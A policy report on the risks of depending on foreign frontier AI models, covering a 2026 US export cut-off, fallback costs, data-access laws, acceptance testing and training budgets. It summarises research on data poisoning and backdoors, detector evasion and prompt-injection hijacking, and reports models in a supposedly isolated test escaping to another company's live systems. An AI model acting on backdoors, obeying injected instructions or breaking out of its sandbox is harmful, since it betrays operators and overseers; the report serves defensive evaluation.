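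Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight of the other models it tried on the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write it too.

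Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result had some outside support. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models also pose. The evidence that Anthropic and Stamos describe looks too weak to justify a worldwide withdrawal. The government's case was stronger as a precaution, since officials had to decide before anyone had finished testing and may have thought a few weeks without a new product was acceptable if it avoided a serious attack. They haven't published evidence that would settle the matter.

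#### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence without publishing a general rule. The department had already used such letters for Nvidia's chips. This one relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the department's regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

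Mayer Brown, also a law firm, found several parts of this new. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners, including Canadians.

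Mayer Brown nonetheless thought the public record gave the government some factual basis for its fear about foreign intelligence services. It also suggested a narrower reading, in which the department was trying to control these two models' dangerous capabilities rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. On either reading, the use of export law matters to dependent states. The department was worried about safety, which American users could also threaten, but the power it had available was over exports. If Washington keeps using export law for this purpose, foreigners will lose access first, even when the government has no dispute with their countries.

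#### Exemptions, lawsuit and reversal

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored that model, the stronger of the two, to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the safer version, stayed offline. A foreign electricity operator therefore still had neither model two weeks after the order.

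By then Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had asked a federal court to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the powers Congress had granted. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, about a week after news of the suit, ending the order that Legion was challenging. Anthropic, which had not sued, had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

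The cut-off lasted only 18 days partly because the order also hurt Americans. A future order may not. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. If suppliers can sort users by nationality, they can obey a similar order without disconnecting anyone in the United States, and fewer American customers will press for its withdrawal.

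### Who gets new models since June

The government soon applied similar pressure to another company without a formal order. At officials' request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become the norm. The administration agreed to a general release on 8 July. The delay lasted only 12 days, but it showed that the government could limit access without writing a letter that anyone could challenge in court.

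Accounts of the government's role conflict. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report from July, says that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. It also includes a White House official's reply that the White House doesn't approve companies' releases. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank consistently criticises the administration, but it accepts that another government might also have restricted Mythos. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with court review.

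The executive order called for a written framework for these reviews, which the White House said it had finished by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The National Security Agency sets the classified test that decides which models the framework covers, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

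*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked officials in October how far industry had influenced the text of the AI framework. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. For a dependent state, that may be the most important question about it.

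The White House also seems to be becoming more involved in the testing. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that, as of November, staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This makes it harder for an ally to know whether a future restriction is based on a test result or a political decision.

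The legal power behind the June order remains available. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that Commerce can withdraw access again when it sees fit, and describes European and Emirati efforts to secure access to the newest models. Hardware controls have also continued to expand. A November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Brazil and Malaysia, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

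Reviews before release may make a repeat of June less likely, because officials can raise concerns before customers have started to rely on a model. But they also make it more likely that foreigners will get new models late. This arrangement is somewhat safer for an operator that mainly needs its present system to keep working, but worse for a cyber-defence agency that needs the newest model as soon as attackers have something similar.

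China could do the same, since it has export controls of its own. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries relying on Chinese open-weight models as a backup would be vulnerable if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing new ones. Beijing could not take back weights they had already downloaded.

### Whether suppliers need foreign customers too much to cut them off

Some people doubt that a serious cut-off will happen, because American AI companies need foreign revenue. These companies have raised enormous sums that only a world market is likely to repay, and cutting off one customer would encourage the others to look for different suppliers. This is a good reason to think a company would rarely cut off a paying country by choice.

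It doesn't show that the company could refuse its own government. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users to lose, was preparing to sell shares to the public and thought the order mistaken, but it complied the same evening. Revenue probably matters more afterwards, since it gives a company a strong reason to negotiate. Anthropic worked with officials for more than two weeks to get the order lifted. It's hard to say how much this shortened the interruption, because officials had said from the start that they might need only a few weeks.

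The government has its own reasons to protect American sales. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that cutting off foreigners pushes them towards Chinese open-weight models. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released a new open model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Japan's Sakana promoted a model as carrying no export-control risk. They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among its top models in 2026.

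These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Z.ai must have begun work on its model long before 12 June, so the order is unlikely to have prompted the model, though it could explain the advertising. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch, and lower prices may explain much of the growth in Chinese models there. Even so, Washington has to expect some loss of business from a general cut-off, and more if the cut-off is bigger or lasts longer.

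The objection fails most clearly for a small country. If a country provides 0.3 per cent of a supplier's revenue, losing it would barely affect the company's finances, and while computing power is scarce, the company could sell the spare capacity to somebody else. Dependence on foreign revenue makes a long, general embargo unlikely, but it offers little protection against sanctions aimed at one country or a brief order like the one in June.

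### Losing access while attackers keep theirs

A cut-off does more harm if the country's attackers still have good models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, had tricked the company's coding agent into doing 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. An export order might take that model away from such a group, but it can't stop the group from using open-weight models it has already downloaded.

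Those models are getting better at intrusion. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. A defender without the best American models would therefore have faced attackers who could use a weaker but still useful model.

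Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country without access becomes like an organisation with old systems and few staff, which faces better attackers but can't use the better defences. The exemptions of 26 June created this situation on a small scale by restoring access to Mythos 5 for American infrastructure companies but not for foreign ones.

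This harm has limits. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that attackers still mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software, which a country can fix without a frontier model. Foreign users also benefit when American defenders repair widely used software, if they install the updates promptly. For now, losing the best model for a few weeks probably does less damage than neglecting basic security for years. The damage from a cut-off should grow as attackers' models improve. It will also affect many organisations that share networks and suppliers, so an electricity operator that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protection.

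### Calculating the expected loss

The simplest way to combine these judgements is to estimate an average yearly loss:

expected yearly loss = chance of a cut-off in a year × days without the model × loss per day

Suppose the operator puts the chance of a cut-off at 10 per cent a year and the loss at €5 million a day, and assumes that a cut-off would last 18 days, as the June controls did. The expected loss is 0.10 × 18 × €5 million, or €9 million a year. A fallback is a second system, tested in advance, that takes over when the main model is unavailable. If it preserves 70 per cent of the function, it saves up to 70 per cent of that loss, or €6.3 million a year. An operator that cares only about the average loss should pay no more than this for the fallback each year. If the fallback takes two days to start, it helps for only 16 of the 18 days and is worth up to €5.6 million a year.

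The 18 days is the only observed number in this calculation. The others are assumptions, and changing them can greatly affect the answer.

| Hypothetical case | Chance per year | Days without the model | Loss per day | Expected yearly loss | Most that a 70% fallback could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order like the one in June 2026 | 10% | 18 | €5 million | €9 million | €6.3 million |
| The same order, but less likely | 2% | 18 | €5 million | €1.8 million | €1.26 million |
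| Only the newest model goes, and the operator returns to an older one within a day | 10% | 1 | €5 million | €0.5 million | €0.35 million |
| Permanent loss, with three months needed to replace the model | 2% | 90 | €5 million | €9 million | €6.3 million |

The third case is closest to what happened to most customers in June. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so a cautious electricity operator wouldn't yet have moved its fault diagnosis to Fable 5 and would have lost nothing. Eighteen days is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a government might suspend a model, but it isn't proof that any important public service would stop for that long.

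In the last case, a permanent cut-off does harm until the operator has a replacement, so the number of days comes from the replacement time in the inventory. For fault diagnosis, the operator expected this to be three months. A 2 per cent chance of a permanent cut-off therefore costs as much on average as a 10 per cent chance of a repeat of the June cut-off. Sanctions can last for years, so even a country that considers them very unlikely should include them in its estimate. It can calculate the average cost of each kind of cut-off separately and add the results.

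The chance of a cut-off is the hardest number to estimate. Companies have sold access to large language models through APIs since about 2020, and the June 2026 cut-off is the only one in those roughly six years. If the rate had been constant, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about one cut-off every 240 years to nearly one a year. The rate almost certainly hasn't been constant, because models have become more dangerous and the government now reviews them before release. Any figure between 1 and 20 per cent is defensible for a friendly state, and the operator should check whether its decision changes within that range. If a fallback costs €1 million a year and the other assumptions hold, it pays for itself once the chance exceeds about 1.6 per cent.

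The loss per day is easier to estimate, since the operator has records of blackouts from before it used AI. If customers lose €10,000 for every undelivered megawatt-hour, a loss of €5 million a day means 500 undelivered megawatt-hours, roughly what 50,000 homes use in a day. That would be a lot of extra blackout from losing a diagnostic tool, so €5 million is probably too high if the operator's engineers can still find faults by hand. It may be too low if they can't, or if a storm brings down many lines during the interruption. The daily loss may also fall as staff adapt or rise as postponed repairs accumulate.

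An average also hides how bad a cut-off year would be. In the first case, the operator loses nothing in nine years out of ten and €90 million in the tenth. A fallback available from the first day would reduce that loss to €27 million. A large company might be content to judge by the average, but a government might reasonably pay more than €6.3 million for that fallback, because the same order could also hit its hospitals and banks.

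## Checking a foreign-trained model before relying on it

A foreign model can also do harm while it appears to work normally, which is harder to notice than a cut-off. The supplier or its government may read what the electricity operator sends to it. The model may behave badly under rare conditions, by design or by accident. Its answers may also carry a political or cultural slant. These risks need separate checks. For instance, running the model domestically can keep the operator's data private, but it doesn't remove flaws in the weights.

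### Who can read the data

The CLOUD Act of 2018 is one of the two American laws that matter most here. In criminal investigations, it lets US authorities use a warrant or similar legal order to make a company under American jurisdiction hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the company stores that data in another country. Chatham House reports growing concern about the Act among US allies. For example, a Canadian government paper of November 2025 warned that foreign legal claims put Canada's data sovereignty at risk.

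Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States for intelligence purposes, and American communications companies can be compelled to help. A court approves the general procedures but not each target, and the companies normally can't tell the people whose communications are collected. Congress has only ever granted this power for a few years at a time, so a buyer should check its current terms.

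In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without the French authorities' consent, he said he could not. He added that this had never happened and that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded. His answer shows that the US government has the legal power to demand such data, but not that it has used that power to obtain French public data. Customers have little means of checking whether it has, because some orders are secret.

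China's rules are broader and give a foreign customer less chance to object. Companies that store data in China must enable the state to access it, according to Chatham House. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and its text makes no exception for data abroad. This matters most for services that Chinese companies host themselves. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek stores users' prompts, the model's responses and account details on servers in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) makes a similar claim about DeepSeek's app, although the committee exists to investigate threats from China and is not a neutral source.

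If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer never receives the questions and so cannot pass them to its government. American officials test Chinese models this way. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff at NIST, the US standards agency, downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on cloud servers they controlled.

Local hosting keeps data from the model's developer, but other companies may still have access to it. If the operator rents its machines from an American cloud provider, the CLOUD Act applies to that provider, though confidential computing can limit what the provider can hand over. The software around the model may also send usage reports abroad. Microsoft warns that model files can contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads them. The operator should therefore scan the files and block outgoing connections.

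### Backdoors in the training data

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. The trigger might be an odd string of characters, a phrase or a whole topic. An operator could use a model with a backdoor for months without noticing anything wrong.

Planting a backdoor takes less tampering than researchers used to think. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The team, which included staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a fairly harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest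 models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because they are trained on so much text. Supplying a fixed number of documents is far easier. Developers also collect much of this text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so the attacker need not be the supplier or its government.

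The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained an existing model further to refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An operator that fine-tunes a model on its own fault records should therefore control who can edit those records.

It's less clear how often such an attack would succeed in practice. It's simple to teach a model to produce gibberish, and a backdoor that sabotages software might need many more documents. The largest model in the study was about a fortieth the size of South Korea's A.X K1. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. But Anthropic researchers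 had earlier found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors they had planted. The evidence shows that planting a backdoor can take little effort, but not that any model in public use contains one.

### DeepSeek's code under political prompts

The best-known test of a real foreign model for hidden behaviour is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike ran the weights of DeepSeek-R1 directly and gave the model 50 programming tasks. It combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan, and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they shouldn't have affected the code.

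When the prompt didn't describe who the code was for, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, this rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls that an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about eight percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code.

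CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone at DeepSeek planned this, and more likely that it was an accidental result of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to treat certain groups as bad may start to behave badly in general when they are mentioned. Other researchers have seen training on a narrow task change a model's behavior more broadly in this way, and call it emergent misalignment.

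Chance may also explain part of the result. Each description produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet figure has a margin of error of about five and a half points either way, and a few of the 121 descriptions will look bad through luck. CrowdStrike reports several statistically significant differences but doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The grading adds some uncertainty too, because another AI model scored the code, and it was right about which code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of the 85 answers that a person checked.

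The refusals are unlikely to be due to chance, however. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. It often worked out a detailed plan before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights themselves, and a customer who hosts the model domestically would get them too.

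For most electricity operators, the more important number is the 19 per cent of answers that were insecure without a political prompt. At that rate, engineers would have to review the code whether or not the model had a hidden bias.

### What American government tests cover

NIST's testing centre, known until recently as CAISI, has published the most detailed official evaluations of Chinese models. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test was for hijacking, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same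 DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

These are serious weaknesses for an operator whose model reads maintenance notes from many contractors. But they don't suggest a planted flaw, since a developer that spends little on security training would get the same results. The testers' employer, the Commerce Department, also had an interest in the findings. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced them as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". American models are also foreign to most countries, so the warning about foreign AI could apply to them too.

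A later evaluation weakens the case that a model's country of origin explains its vulnerability to hijacking. In July 2026, NIST tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When the testers used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. A buyer therefore needs results for the exact model it plans to use.

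Two published government evaluations also don't establish that the models they tested are safe for a foreign government to rely on. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour among the duties of the centre, formerly called CAISI. The centre's report on GLM-5.2 covers general ability, cyber skills, hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on backdoors. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrates on what that model can do to others.

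### Searching for a backdoor

In 2026, researchers published several ways to look for backdoors, all of which have trouble because the buyer doesn't know the trigger. Microsoft's scanner, released in February, relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment affects the model's internal workings as a trigger would. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights and reported few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It has more difficulty with open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which an operator would fear most.

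The memorisation may also be too weak for the scanner to work. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of it in a backdoored model they had trained themselves. They instead train a second model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Because this training doesn't include the trigger, the differences should be largest near it.

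The researchers tested this method on eight backdoored models, ranking 518 groups of prompts for each. On a scale where 1 means the prompts most related to the backdoor come first, their basic measure scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The ranking is useful to an investigator willing to read through the top of the list. But the method needs a clean model for comparison and a set of prompts that includes some near the trigger, and the researchers had added a few such groups by hand.

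The largest trial so far is less encouraging. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights for *ToxScreen*. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know the trigger. Three methods that search automatically for suspicious inputs never found the planted trigger, but found other inputs that bypassed the safeguards. Testing candidate triggers one at a time worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list along with about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words). A buyer couldn't be sure that their list included the trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though a model whose safeguards are unusually easy to bypass may deserve suspicion.

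Attackers can also make backdoors harder to detect. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models were tiny by current standards, and the method did worse when the backdoor's maker had trained the model to evade it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found a similar weakness in older detectors, which did well on standard tests but often failed if the attacker had trained the backdoor more or less intensively than usual.

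These scans are still worth running, because they take little effort compared with the harm an undetected backdoor could do, and they would catch a careless attacker. But a clean result is weak evidence that a capable attacker hasn't planted a backdoor. All four 2026 methods also need the weights, or at least access to the model's internal activity, so a customer with only API access can't use them and has to rely on the supplier's own checks.

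### Measuring political and cultural slant

Slant is easier to find than a backdoor, because it shows up in answers to ordinary questions. It matters little in a model that diagnoses broken power lines, but a lot in one that helps pupils with history or drafts briefings for ministers.

Testers have to check for political slant in more than one language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* measured the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that models' answers agreed with, comparing one American model with four Chinese ones in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A government that tested it only in English would have missed most of the slant. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US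 Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on an earlier and smaller set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models.

This comparison covers models from only two countries, and an agency of one of them chose the questions. It also measures slant in only one direction, so a model that repeated every White House talking point could still get a perfect score. American models may also be slanted. Uren (2025) discussed CrowdStrike's findings under a headline accusing both DeepSeek and Elon Musk's Grok of following a party line.

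A state that depends on foreign models needs its own questions to test them for political slant, on subjects its people argue about, such as a disputed border or the colonial period. It should ask models from several countries these questions in each of its official languages. The graders should hold different political views and shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. Cultural slant is harder to score, because there may be no correct answer about, say, how a doctor should speak to an elderly patient's family. For cultural questions, it is probably enough to show ministers the range of answers and let them decide which they can accept.

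### An acceptance procedure

If the electricity operator wants to use an open-weight foreign model for fault diagnosis, it should first run the model on a machine with no connection to its real systems or the internet. It should test that isolation before loading the model. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models in a test environment that it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test rather than the models.

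The operator should also test the same version of the model that it will use. It can record a digital fingerprint of the tested files and compare it with that of the installed files. NIST tested GLM-5.2 in the same compressed version that the developer serves to customers, and reproduced some of the developer's published scores to rule out mistakes in its own set-up.

The operator should test the model on the actual job rather than rely on general benchmarks alone, as CrowdStrike also advises. It has records of past faults with known causes, so it can compare the model's diagnoses with its engineers'. It should then repeat some cases with one irrelevant detail changed or added, such as the name of the country or a mention of a quarrel with the producer state, and check that the diagnosis stays the same. Other cases should include a malicious instruction hidden in a maintenance note, to test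 whether it can hijack the model.

Restricting the model's permissions is the best protection against whatever the tests miss, because it limits the harm regardless of the cause. The model only needs to read logs and suggest likely faults, so it can work without passwords, email or any control over circuit breakers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns users that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises them to set explicit limits. The operator should enforce these limits in the surrounding software, since a hijacked model may ignore written instructions.

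Once the model is in use, the operator should log each input, each answer, the model's version and what the engineers did next. If someone later discovers a trigger, the operator can search the logs for it. The logs would be valuable to an attacker, so they should stay under the operator's control.

Every update needs another round of tests, which can be a lot of work because new versions arrive quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, less than two months after GLM-5.2, according to NIST. An operator that holds the weights can keep using the old version until the new one passes. If the operator uses an API instead, the supplier may change the model or its filters at any time, so the operator should also run a short, fixed set of tests every day.

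Few operators could do all this alone. In the United States, NIST's testing centre has agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI before federal departments buy it. A similar office in a dependent state could scan a model's files, look for backdoors and measure slant once, so that each operator only had to test the model on its own tasks.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the model gives a dangerous diagnosis at random in a proportion p of cases. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, with 95 per cent confidence, the operator solves

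(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the operator makes 40 diagnoses a day, or 14,600 a year, the rule gives these limits.

| Clean tests in a row | Highest plausible failure rate | Dangerous diagnoses a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,460 |
| 300 | 1% | 146 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 15 |
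| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 or 2 |

If one of the tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The operator shouldn't discard that failure as a fluke and report the rest as a clean run.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the model will handle in use. Asking about 100 old faults 30 times each gives fewer than 3,000 independent tests, because a model that gets a fault right once will usually get it right again. Tests drawn from a mild summer are also weak evidence of how the model will perform in an ice storm.

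A different calculation applies when the model already fails fairly often and the operator wants to know whether some detail in the prompt makes it fail more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate like the one CrowdStrike reported, from 19 to 27.2 per cent, the operator would need about 410 independent answers with the detail and another 410 without it.

Random testing is unlikely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. If a backdoor causes a wrong diagnosis whenever a certain phrase appears in the logs, and that phrase turns up by chance in one log in a million, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. The operator would almost certainly see no failures and conclude, correctly, that the average failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. But an attacker who knows the phrase could make the model fail every time, and would probably do so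 when it would cause the most harm. Running more random tests would hardly change this, so the operator should also limit the model's permissions and keep engineers who can diagnose faults without it.

### Whether a domestic model would be safer

Domestic models have many of the same flaws as foreign ones, because their developers use the same public data, the same software tools and often the same base models, many of them American. A country therefore cannot avoid all these problems by using a domestic model.

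The experiments support this objection. Someone who publishes 250 poisoned web pages may affect every developer who collects them, whatever their nationality. Being smaller doesn't protect a national model either, since Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents for every model they trained. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. It showed largely the same bias as R1, and often a stronger one. A domestic company that trains its model on a foreign model's answers could import that model's bias without noticing.

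Training a model domestically changes who can interfere with it. A foreign government can't simply order a domestic company to hand over data or alter the model, although the company may still rent American servers. The country's own government gains that power instead, and might use it to read citizens' questions or push the answers in its favour. People who distrust their government may therefore not consider the domestic model safer.

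The bigger technical advantage of a domestic model is that investigators may be able to see how it was made. If the developer trained it from scratch and kept the data, investigators can search the data for poisoned documents, remove them and retrain the model. But this depends more on openness than on nationality. Switzerland's Apertus, which Chatham House describes as a fully open public model designed to be easy to audit, offers some of the same benefit to other countries. An open foreign model may be easier to check than a domestic one that a company adapted from weights whose history it doesn't know.

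## Working out what a home-trained frontier model would cost

A government has to pay for training if it wants a model that no foreign state can withdraw and whose training data its own investigators can search. Published estimates of the cost range from a few million dollars to many billions. Much of the difference arises because some estimates cover only the final training run, while others include everything a developer spends before and after it. The cost of the final run is the easiest to calculate.

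### The final training run

The usual rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

To predict the next token, the model does about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for each active weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more per active weight. A weight is active if the model uses it for that token. Older designs use all their weights for every token, but most large models are now "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many parts. A.X K1, for example, has 519 billion weights, of which only 33 billion are active.

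The cost follows in two steps:

chip-hours = training operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price of a chip-hour

A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned diffusion rule, could train a model with 300 billion active weights on about 55 trillion tokens. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as an Nvidia H200 roughly can, the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million, and 20,000 chips would finish it in 145 days.

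A price of $2 an hour per chip is plausible for a large customer. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion. At the midpoint of $40,000 a chip, spread over four years of constant use, the hardware costs $1.14 an hour, before electricity, staff and the owner's profit. But a government that insists on owning its chips would have to pay $600 million to $1 billion upfront for 20,000 of them, then find other uses for them after the training run.

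For A.X K1, the formula gives 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the larger run. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started with the chips and time it had, then worked out how large a model it could train. It planned for 1,024 H200s running for 75 days at 3.84 × 10^14 operations a second each, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Those 1.8 million chip-hours would cost $3.7 million at $2 an hour.

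Dividing the work by the actual 73 days and 1,024 to 1,536 chips gives 2.0 to 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, or roughly half to four-fifths of the planned rate. An estimate based only on chips and days, such as the earlier figure of a twenty-fifth of 10^26, is higher because it assumes every chip always ran at full speed. The formula ignores some of the work, so the true rate was probably a little higher. A planner should still allow for such a shortfall. At half the assumed speed, the $140 million run would cost $280 million and take most of a year.

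### What the final run leaves out

A developer has to find out what works before it starts the final training run. Before training A.X K1, SK Telecom tried its design on a model with 20 billion weights. One way of saving computation looked promising in small experiments but behaved unreliably in the dry runs, so the company dropped it. If it had discovered this halfway through the final run, it might have lost weeks of work on a thousand chips.

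The following budget is hypothetical, but it shows how quickly the other items add up.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 10^26 operations | $140 million |
| Failed and repeated runs | A fifth of the final run | $28 million |
| Experiments | Twice the final run | $280 million |
| Post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant | Three-tenths of the final run | $42 million |
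| Staff | 200 people for two years at $500,000 a year | $200 million |
| Data | Licences, scanning and cleaning | $50 million |
| Total | | $740 million |

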